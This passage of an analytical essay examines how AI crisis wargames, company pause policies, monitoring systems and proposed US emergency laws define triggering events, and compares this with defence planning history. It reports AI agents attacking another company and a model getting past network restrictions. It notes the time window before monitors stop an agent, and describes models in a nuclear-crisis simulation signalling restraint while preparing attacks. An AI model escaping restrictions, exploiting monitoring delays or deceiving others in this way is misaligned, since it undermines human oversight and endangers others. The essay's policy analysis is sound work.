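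This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection, so an agent could have an hour before anyone stops it. Once the order is given, a system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. To test whether an hour is too long, a red team could start an attack inside a sealed network and record how far it got before the pause.

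OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so this condition came more from a real incident than from a rehearsed one. Incidents also led to two of the company's broadest pauses. It stopped some training for two weeks after the July attack, and IT之家 reports that it halted training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days after one of them got past network restrictions on 20 September. An incident is easy to recognise as a reason to stop, but a plan that relies on one activates only after something has gone wrong.

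OpenAI has since moved towards a different kind of rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company was also holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

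Under a rule like this, work stops unless someone shows that it is safe enough to continue, so nobody has to detect a danger first. This helps when the danger is hard to measure. The conflict of interest remains, because the company both writes and reviews the safety case. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an aspiration.

### Anthropic's pause and its rivals

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

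The old condition depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, which it could examine. The new one also depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, and it has little or no information about their unreleased models. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so under a condition like this no company would have to pause at the point when they were all most tempted to rush.

A serious argument for the change is that a pause by Anthropic alone avoids less harm if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model. In the cost-loss rule, this makes *L* smaller and raises the threshold for pausing. The argument works fairly well for harms that criminals could cause with any company's model, but badly for harms that Anthropic's own model might cause during training, such as breaking into another company's network, because a pause would prevent those whatever its rivals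 did.

OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception for competition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. But it must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Both companies' exceptions are based on reasoning about competition and would be easy to test in a game like *Intelligence Rising*. Half the groups could play with the exception and half without, to see whether it leads companies to drop their safeguards one after another.

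Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But in the same month, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. "Satisfied" is a poor activation condition because only Anthropic can say when it applies, though the outside evaluators who now work inside the company may be able to tell whether its answer is reasonable.

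InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research to improve later ones. The wait starts when training ends, which is hard to dispute. Its length is more debatable, especially as Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. These round numbers look like they are based on judgement rather than testing. Anthropic could derive a length by planting faults in a model and timing how long evaluators take to find them. If they usually needed 40 days, a 14-day wait would be too short.

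Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This resembles the pledge that Anthropic weakened, but it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. OpenAI called for industry-wide thresholds on the same day, 30 November. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common rules. The proposed test would partly use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but someone would still have to show which value makes a model too hard to monitor.

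### What would let a government step in

American proposals mostly concern attacks and dangerous capabilities, although players in RAND's games have also called for thresholds based on job losses. The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest link between an observed event and an emergency power. Companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow or shut down the system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

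Two members of Congress introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that they cited the attack. But the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The sponsors could have found this gap quickly by checking their draft against the attack.

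The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Accountants can check these figures, so they are hard to dispute, but a dangerous new model might not have earned anything yet.

Under the American AI Security Act, the planned release of a powerful model would trigger a government review. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead stops the work when time runs out. The bill's approach protects companies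 from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

An executive order of 2 June 2026, already in force, tells agencies to develop a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, so a worrying result wouldn't by itself give officials the power to stop a release.

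*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. During those 18 months, the Secretary might have to decide whether to order a halt without the regular test results that would help justify one.

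Officials could test any of these powers on existing scenarios. In the first turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency, the Department of Homeland Security might lack an incident report identifying the company it needs to order to shut down. By the second turn, switching off the developer's own machines might no longer stop the agents.

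## How the assumed event shapes what a game recommends

In all four games of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down infected machines and complained that the government had no good way to do it. In RAND's games about mass unemployment, players worried about tax revenue. Both reactions make sense, but a government has to spend its money before it knows which crisis is coming, so it would help to know which requests players would have made regardless of the event.

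### Five kinds of crisis

RAND has published findings on enough events for a rough comparison. In Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025, China gains an advantage. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of RAND's findings, describes US intelligence discovering LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that writes software and repairs its flaws. The United States starts to lose access to Chinese networks as China patches the weaknesses that access relied on. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove it was responsible.

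RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. Income tax would then bring in less money just as more people needed help.

The table compares these two sets of games with three that RAND built around rogue agents, an AI-designed virus and a Chinese influence campaign. "Partly" means players lacked something but didn't clearly ask for it, or asked for a narrower version of it.

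| | Rogue agents | Chinese cyber advantage | AI-designed virus | Economic disruption | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Smith and colleagues | *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* | Shenk and colleagues | RAND | RAND |
| Games | 4 | 6 | 10 | 26 | 7 |
| Written playbooks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government ability to monitor and analyse advanced AI | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
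| Cooperation with other countries | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Arrangements with AI companies | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Faster attribution | Yes | Partly | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Protection of infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Partly |
| Found under this event only | Rules of engagement for a rogue AI | Sabotaging or stealing the rival's model | Biological surveillance and early warning | Emergency spending powers tied to job losses | Better coordination between federal and state governments |

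The first column draws on a detailed list of seven capabilities and five playbooks. The others draw on short summaries or, for Cyber Surprise, on the newsletter, so players may have raised subjects marked "Not listed".

Playbooks appear under every event, but this is the least informative row in the table, because a game about a crisis unrelated to AI would probably recommend them too. RAND designed the games to find out which issues, capabilities and playbooks matter in a crisis, and its notetakers listen for all three. They also record needs that a discussion only implies.

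The playbooks also have so little in common that a government that wrote one would still need to write the others. Players facing rogue agents wanted plans for public messaging and for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure. The economic games led to a call for playbooks on dealing with dominant AI companies, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

The skills needed for attribution also depend on the assumed event. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to know who owned the AI agents and whether the attack was an accident. In the influence campaign, they struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign interference. An analyst who can trace software may not be able to tell whether a protest outside a data centre is genuine, so a budget for "attribution" could easily fund one of these skills and leave out the other.

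The strongest candidate for a no-regret measure is probably the government's ability to analyse AI, because players wanted it for different reasons. Players facing rogue agents needed to understand them to build countermeasures. After the economic games, RAND recommended independent evaluation so that officials wouldn't have to rely on what AI companies report about themselves. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players had to judge whether an American company's claim to have reached AGI was true. The same staff could plausibly do much of this work. But all of these games are about AI, so we should expect them to recommend people who understand it, and they can't show whether the money would be better spent on more nurses or spare transformers.

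A recommendation from a game about one event may be useful in many others. Players in the virus games ranked biological surveillance as their highest priority, and it would also help against a virus that AI had no role in creating. Rules of engagement for a rogue AI are much harder to apply to other events.

Recommendations can also easily recur across events by chance. Suppose there are 20 standard recommendations in national security, and each set of games produces 8 of them at random. Each recommendation then has a 40% chance of appearing under any one event and about a 32% chance of appearing under at least three events out of five, so about six of the 20 would recur that often by chance. The chance of appearing under all five is only 1%, but the only recommendation in the table that clearly does so is the one RAND was looking for.

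### One attack, three culprits

Robot Insurgency allows a closer comparison because players discussed several culprits for the same attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking the cooperation that the other two responses require.

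The same players considered the same attack in the same room, so the assumed culprit is the obvious explanation for their different responses. But the comparison isn't an experiment. Players discussed the possibilities together and may have exaggerated the contrast between them. A group that believed China really was responsible might also be more hesitant to start a confrontation than one discussing the idea in the abstract.

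Players also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was to blame. Smith and colleagues list stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military systems, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The players regarded these as no-regret measures, and they do make sense for every culprit on the list, but in each case the culprit had carried out a cyberattack on machines. Plans to neutralise delivery robots would do little for a country with a new virus or ten million unemployed. Isolating a data centre also hurts whoever depends on it, so a country could well regret doing it on weak evidence.

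The requests changed again in the second turn, once players learned that rogue agents were responsible. All four groups wanted to counterattack, with options ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted cooperation with China, including a back channel set up before any crisis. Earlier in the session, the same players had been discussing possible Chinese aggression.

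Headline findings can omit how often players made a request. According to the report's key takeaways, "many participants" saw a need for secure communications and backup systems. The detailed findings show that players raised backup systems in all four games but secure communications in only one. Someone who reads only the key takeaways would give the two equal weight. The shorter summaries behind the rest of the table may also omit how often players made each request.

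### Reasons to distrust the comparison

RAND did not assign players to events at random. Most of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, while the economic games included business and civil-society leaders. Business leaders might bring up taxes even in a game about rogue agents, so we can't tell from the table how much the event shaped the recommendations and how much the choice of players did.

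A game's recommendations depend on its players' beliefs as well as on the event it assumes. In Two Moonshots, everyone had to consider how to respond to China, because they all faced the same Chinese programme and the same American company asking for help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

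The organisers also interpreted the discussions. RAND analysts who had watched Robot Insurgency reviewed the notes to pick out the most important judgements. For the economic games, an internal AI tool combined the findings and people then checked them. Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports on four of the five events in the table, as well as the report on Two Moonshots. This is not improper, but analysts who have just written up one game may notice the same themes in the next.

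RAND could test for this without much effort. It could black out references to the event in each set of notes and ask outsiders to list the recommendations. In some games, the facilitator could also ask only what the president should do, without mentioning capabilities or playbooks. If players still asked for playbooks, the request would be more convincing.

RAND has also combined findings across events, as Girven said it eventually would. One synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. A finding that recurred in all five would be more credible than one from Robot Insurgency alone.

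A total for all 26 games can't show whether a recommendation depends on the scenario. If players asked for an emergency off switch in 20 games, for example, the six exceptions could be every game set in Korea. Checking this requires a count for each scenario, but RAND's summary of the synthesis lists the scenarios and doesn't show which findings came from which.

The two reports may also use some of the same games, since their dates overlap and Business and Civil Society is one of the two scenarios in the economic report. RAND describes the purpose of both in the same words, as preparing for a time when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". If both reports recommend the same thing, some of that agreement could come from one conversation that RAND counted twice.

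### Changing the scenario on purpose

Better evidence comes from games in which researchers give different teams different versions of a crisis. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this with 107 people from academic, intelligence, military and government backgrounds, in 21 teams, for *Human vs. Machine* (2024). In the scenario, a US carrier group meets many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams have to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that the weapon was very accurate and others that it wasn't, and they also varied how well the crew had trained.

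In the second move, every team learned that the weapon had killed members of the Chinese militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced one that wanted to keep the status quo. The teams' earlier choices didn't affect this briefing, so differences in play couldn't build up as they do in *Intelligence Rising*.

China's attitude changed the teams' decisions, but the crew's training made no detectable difference. The weapon's accuracy seemed to matter, though the result was not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With only about ten teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

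The players had good reason to respond differently to a hostile China, because the experiment had changed a relevant fact in the scenario. But scriptwriters choose such facts, often in a single line, so a team's recommendation for handling China depends partly on how the scriptwriter described China.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, another wargame study, links different assumptions about cyber weapons to different dangers. Overconfidence in a way of hacking an opponent encourages more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Weaknesses in a country's own systems encourage its leaders to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. A game that assumed only a way of hacking the opponent would probably produce advice about overconfidence, and might produce none about automation.

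Designers can also vary the event within a game and base their recommendations on how the results differ. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) considered how the target, the attacker and the effects of a cyberattack might affect whether it became a national security incident. Attacks on civilian nuclear power, and on sectors closely linked to the rest of the economy, were the most likely to escalate. The report therefore suggests concentrating government resources on energy, transport, communications, water and nuclear power.

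That is a better basis for setting priorities than a game with one target. But it ranks sectors by what happens after an attack and leaves out how often attacks occur. A sector that criminals hit every month might deserve more money than one where an attack would be worse but is very unlikely.

### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers can repeat a game far more often if language models play it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leadership more willing to take risks.

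In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers showing how severe each was. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more severe one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

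Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios covered crises such as a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only 33% when there was one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. In their games against each other, Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as apparently passive in the open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal under either condition.

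The percentages look more impressive than they should because they come from so few games. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one, but three of those four were against Claude, which won every game it played against a rival without a deadline.

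The stories also changed along with the deadlines. A contest over resources with a deadline differs from a test of an alliance in more than its timetable. Payne could separate the two effects by running each story with and without the sentence that sets the deadline, and having each pair of models play the same number of games. Models could play a few hundred games at little expense, which would give a much clearer answer than 21 games.

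### From models to people

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their Taiwan crisis scenario to two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results are outdated as a measure of AI abilities, but the comparison is still useful because people and models played the same game.

Each model simulated 80 games with teams of six invented players, whose backgrounds the researchers based on those of the real players. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, and GPT-4 matched them on 8. Both models responded to China's attitude, as the human teams had. The models were more prone to escalate than the human teams in the first move, but Lamparth and colleagues found no clear pattern in the second. Payne summarizes their work as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than people, but leaves out this difference between the two moves.

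The researchers ran the game with and without three presidential priorities in the instructions: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels about 17 more times per 100 games. Avoiding escalation was last on the list, so the model may have treated the list as a ranking. Still, a designer who added the priorities to prevent escalation would have got the opposite result.

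The simulated players made short speeches and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to argue. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In games like RAND's, disagreement among the players is one way that analysts find the important issues, so a simulated committee that agrees about everything would hide those issues.

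The length of the simulated conversation also changed the results. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out a discussion instead of choosing actions directly, they were closer to the human teams in aggressiveness but chose more actions than the humans did. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about how players behave by changing a setting that doesn't exist for human players.

Each of Payne's models decided for a whole country, with no committee. A real leader has advisers who may refuse to go along, and has to live with the consequences. Lamparth and colleagues note that earlier attempts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play and more nuclear use. Newer language models may imitate people better, but showing that requires giving them and a group of people the same game. Payne similarly argues that simulations are useful for strategy only if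 researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning.

Models could still save time in designing games for people. RAND could try 50 variations of a scenario on several models, find the few details that seem to change the models' decisions, and test only those on officials. This approach would miss any detail that affects people but not models, so RAND should also test a few variations that experienced facilitators consider important.

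### Why a rehearsed event seems likelier

A game can also change how likely people think the event it assumes is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to expect success than people who imagined a bad one.

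Carroll attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge an event as likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Imagining Carter's victory made it easier to picture but gave people no new information about the voters.

Players in a crisis game do much more imagining than Carroll's subjects did. They spend two hours on the event, hear briefings and argue over what to do. An official who has just played Robot Insurgency may well think rogue agents are more likely than they did before the game, and someone who has played Viral Uplift may raise their estimate of the risk from engineered viruses. Both may then go back to departments that are deciding what to buy.

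Players may have good reason to change their minds. An official might learn from an expert in the room that an attack is easier than they had thought. To separate this from the effect of imagining the event, organisers could ask players to estimate the probability of several events before and after the game, and ask the same of a similar group that reads the same technical briefing but doesn't play. If the players' estimates rose more, the extra rise would be hard to attribute to information.

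Detail can cause a related error. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a test they gave to 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year.

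An invasion plus a break in relations can't be more likely than a break in relations with or without an invasion, because every future that contains both events contains the break. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the version with the invasion and 0.14% for the version that didn't mention one. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations and made it easier to believe.

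A good scenario includes details that make the crisis vivid for the players, but each added detail makes that exact crisis less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a huge cyberattack in the next 18 months, a 5% chance that rogue agents are responsible if it happens, and a 20% chance that such agents then start taking over factories. The chance of the full story is 10% × 5% × 20%, or 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same effect.

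An unlikely story can be a good test of a plan, but its vividness is not evidence for buying equipment that is useful only if every detail comes true. Tversky and Kahneman found that people less often judged a detailed story more likely than one part of it when they thought about numbers of cases instead of a percentage. RAND's facilitators could therefore ask players to imagine 1,000 possible versions of the next 18 months, count those with a huge cyberattack, and then count how many of those involve rogue agents.

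### Assumptions that players can't reject

Players who argue about whether the event could happen may never respond to it, so designers tell them to accept the premise. "Violet teaming", a method that examines a technology's benefits, misuse and introduction together, shows what a group can gain by doing so.

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of people and the environment for dangerous organisms. Groups of four or five experts worked through three sessions, each with about an hour for discussion. They played defence advisers choosing an AI capability to develop, then attackers deciding whether to acquire the same capability, and finally officials who had to introduce it safely. Each session fixed their role, objective, resources and constraints.

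Because the exercise fixed so many details, the groups could be specific. Many people worry that AI tools for biology will help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. When the groups tried to use their chosen capability in an attack, they found it made the work slower and more complicated than simpler methods would have. The capability was more useful for flooding the monitoring system with false alarms to distract from a real attack. Batalis and colleagues credit this finding partly to the focus on one defined technology. A general discussion of AI and biology might well have stayed focused on pathogen design.

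The groups could reach that conclusion because the attackers, though they had to accept the technology as described, were free to decide that it wasn't worth having. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players have to accept that rogue agents are taking over factories. A player who thinks the agents would run out of computing power can't express that doubt through any decision in the game, so the objection may never appear in the findings.

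The workshop also assumed that the capability would be introduced. In the last session, the groups had to find a way to introduce it, and no session asked them to consider abandoning it. Batalis and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it kept people working on solutions and made them more willing to discuss the risks openly. Groups did revise or reprioritise some of their earlier ideas. But groups told to find a way to introduce a capability will usually find one, so their plans are poor evidence that the government should introduce it.

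Organisers can fix a game's premise and still let players dispute it. The violet-teaming workshop ended each session with a short debrief in which experts could point out problems with the scenario. RAND could go further and ask each player to write down the assumption they found least believable and which of their recommendations they would withdraw without it. If eight of twelve players doubted that the agents could run a factory, RAND could change that detail in the next game and see whether anyone still asked for electromagnetic pulse weapons.

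## How planning scenarios have shaped armed forces and pandemic preparations

AI crisis games are too recent for many of their recommendations to have been included in budgets. Armed forces and health departments have planned around scenarios for much longer, and some later faced an event that differed from the one they had planned for.

### From a threat to a budget

In 2002, the US Department of Defense set up a common process for deciding what force structure it needs to meet threats. *Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the steps.

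Policy officials begin with a defence planning scenario, which covers a plausible threat, the enemy's capabilities, American objectives and the assumptions everyone should use. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior officer, turns this into a concept of operations, which describes how US forces would fight and lists the main units they would need, such as ships and fighter squadrons. Cost and programme analysts then refine the numbers and types of units. Finally, each armed service analyses the results itself, works out what forces it needs and asks for the money.

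An assumption made in the first step of planning can change the size of the force required in the last. To use invented numbers, suppose a scenario calls for 300 aircraft that can fly on the first day of a war. The Air Force needs 375 aircraft if it assumes that 80% of its fleet will be ready, and 500 if it assumes 60%, even though the enemy and the concept of operations are the same. GAO found that all four services tended to assume high readiness while also reporting problems that would take four years or more to fix.

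The department told planners not to treat the forces in these documents as requirements. Senior leaders were supposed to weigh the risks across several threats and then decide what they could afford.

### Two wars at once

By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the prospect of war with it could no longer justify the size of American forces. Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, used his Bottom-Up Review to plan instead for two smaller wars at nearly the same time. In the illustrative scenarios, Iraq invaded Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and North Korea invaded South Korea. Planners estimated the force needed to win one such war and doubled it to get much of the total.

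| | One war | Doubled | Planned force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 4–5 | 8–10 | 10 |
| Air Force fighter wings, including reserves | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Heavy bombers | 100 | 200 | Up to 184 |
| Aircraft carriers, including one in reserve | 4–5 | 8–10 | 12 |

The force has fewer than twice the bombers needed for one war because planners expected some of them to fight in the first war and then move to the second. It has more than twice the carriers because the Navy also wanted carriers near distant coasts in peacetime, although the review concluded that ten would be enough for two wars. Planning for two wars therefore explains most of this force, but not the extra carriers.

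Aspin's team had also considered a cheaper standard, in which US forces would win one war while holding off the enemy in the other, then win the second. Critics nicknamed it "win-lose-lose", and Aspin dropped it. The assumed strength of the Iraqi and North Korean armies was the same under both standards, so the size of the US force depended on how much risk the government would accept as well as on the two invasions.

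In *Bottom-Up Review: Analysis of Key DOD Assumptions* (1995), GAO found that the Department of Defense had not fully analysed whether its plan would work. Planners had assumed that units on peacekeeping missions could leave quickly for a war, that there would be enough transport and support units, and that National Guard brigades would be ready in time. The plan depended on these assumptions. For example, if transport aircraft were still needed for Iraq, the divisions for Korea would arrive late.

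The two-war standard had helped to cut forces after the Cold War. The next major review, in 1997, kept it and renamed the conflicts "major theater wars". That December, the National Defense Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress had asked for, called the standard a "force-protection mechanism", meaning that it had become a way to justify the forces the services already had. GAO concluded in 1998 that the review had left important alternatives to the existing force unexamined.

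### Scenarios that protect existing forces

A close match between a scenario and a force doesn't show which came first. Planners may have bought the force to suit the scenario, or the people in charge of the force may have chosen a scenario that required it.

Officials told GAO that in the 1990s each service had used its own assumptions and analysis, which tended to favour the forces it liked. That left Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary when the 2002 process began, with no objective way to choose between more ships for the Navy and more fighters for the Air Force. He wanted to end this practice, and a shared scenario would at least mean that the services based their arguments on the same war.

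The services apparently got around this by using their part in the process to get the forces they favoured into the common starting point, according to what officials who ran the process told GAO. The services then stayed close to that starting point, so their analysis supported the forces they had already planned. Officials on both sides also said the services were reluctant to do or share bolder analysis because they feared it would put their forces at risk.

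That last claim is more credible because some of the services' own officials made it. The officials who ran the process may have held grudges, and two of their three offices had already withdrawn from it. The Department of Defense objected that parts of the report reflected the views of particular organisations, and said the services routinely tested their assumptions for internal use. Budget constraints could also explain the services' caution. Salaries, existing units and contracts take up most of a service's budget, so an analyst who designs a radically different force is unlikely to see it funded.

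Ordering a service to test its assumptions can produce findings it would be unlikely to volunteer if it were protecting a favourite aircraft. In preparing its 2019 budget request, the Air Force compared different rates of buying the F-35 fighter with spending on munitions and the defence of bases. It found that it could reduce risk by keeping F-35 purchases steady instead of increasing them and spending the savings on munitions.

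The scenarios were also too detailed to vary easily. Officials needed one to two years to produce and approve the most detailed document for a single threat, and they gave up making new ones in 2012. The Joint Staff stopped writing new concepts of operations for the process in 2015 and retired the existing ones in March 2018, but the services kept using them. Some updated the old concepts on their own, so their results were no longer comparable. Designers of AI exercises who want more realism should probably keep in mind that people will be reluctant to change a script that took a year to agree on.

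The 2018 defence strategy was a partial test of whether scenarios shape forces, because it named China and Russia as the main threats in place of countries such as Iraq. Policy officials said that the available concepts of operations still relied on overwhelming force, which was unrealistic against such opponents, and that the services' analysis still supported the forces they had planned. A 2016 memo by two of the department's leaders had already concluded that wars and large budget cuts, rather than the scenario process, had caused the big shifts in spending since the Cold War. On this evidence, the scenarios of the 2010s did little to shape the force. It is less clear whether the services adjusted the scenarios to suit their plans or leaders ignored them.

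GAO now lists all three of its 2019 recommendations as implemented. In April 2021 the deputy defence secretary created a group to guide and check the department's analysis. A February 2022 memo told analysts to include at least one case from the common starting point and to expect others that differ from it. They must also offer leaders several options and test how results change if new technology performs worse or better than expected. These instructions address the faults GAO found, but they don't show that any service has since produced analysis that threatens its own forces. The memo also doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date.

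### One war or many

Well before GAO's report, Paul Davis, the RAND analyst whose review described scenario discovery, proposed a different way of planning. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), he argued for developing capabilities that would work in a wide range of circumstances, within a budget that forces planners to choose. A planner might start with a job, such as stopping an armoured invasion, and then vary the warning time, the size of the enemy and the number of usable airfields. A force that succeeds only with ten days' warning would look much less attractive in this analysis than in an official scenario that allows ten days.

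Planners need specific cases to size a force. To decide whether an army needs eight divisions or twelve, they have to assume an enemy of some size, a distance to cover and a date by which to arrive. Aiming for an "adaptable" force isn't enough to settle the number. This is the usual reply to Davis, but it is a weak objection because he also uses specific cases and named enemies. He objects to giving one official case so much authority that nobody looks at the others.

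Other studies of the Pentagon reach similar conclusions. Michael Fitzsimmons's *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019) finds that the department's demands for detail and agreement got in the way of exploring different futures. *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (2019), by Michael Mazarr and colleagues at RAND, accepts that planners need scenarios but warns against relying on a narrow set of them.

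The argument has since moved to Taiwan. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that interim Pentagon guidance had made a sudden Chinese seizure of Taiwan the department's "sole pacing scenario", the one it would measure its forces against. The case for this is that China is the most capable opponent, and spreading limited money over every possible war could leave the US unready for the hardest one. Supporters can also argue that a force able to stop China should manage a weaker enemy.

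Experience in Iraq is a reason to doubt that a force prepared for large wars can also handle smaller ones. In 2003 the force that the US had planned for two conventional wars defeated the Iraqi army within weeks. It then faced years of roadside bombs. The insurgency was a smaller war than the ones in the plan, but it needed different equipment, and the Pentagon had to rush thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to troops.

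The more a force specialised for Taiwan gives up in other scenarios, the more weight Taiwan needs to justify it. In a made-up example, a specialised force would succeed in 90% of Taiwan scenarios but only 30% of the others, while a more general force of the same cost would succeed in 70% and 60%. Let *w* be the weight that leaders put on Taiwan, reflecting both its likelihood and its importance. The specialised force is better on average when 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*) is greater than 70*w* + 60(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.6. Anyone who plans for Taiwan alone is in effect setting *w* at 1, and it would be better to state and defend that choice.

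A single Taiwan scenario can also be too narrow for planning the defense of Taiwan itself. China could blockade the island for months instead of trying to seize it quickly, and the defenders might then need cargo ships and fuel as much as missiles.

### Britain prepares for influenza

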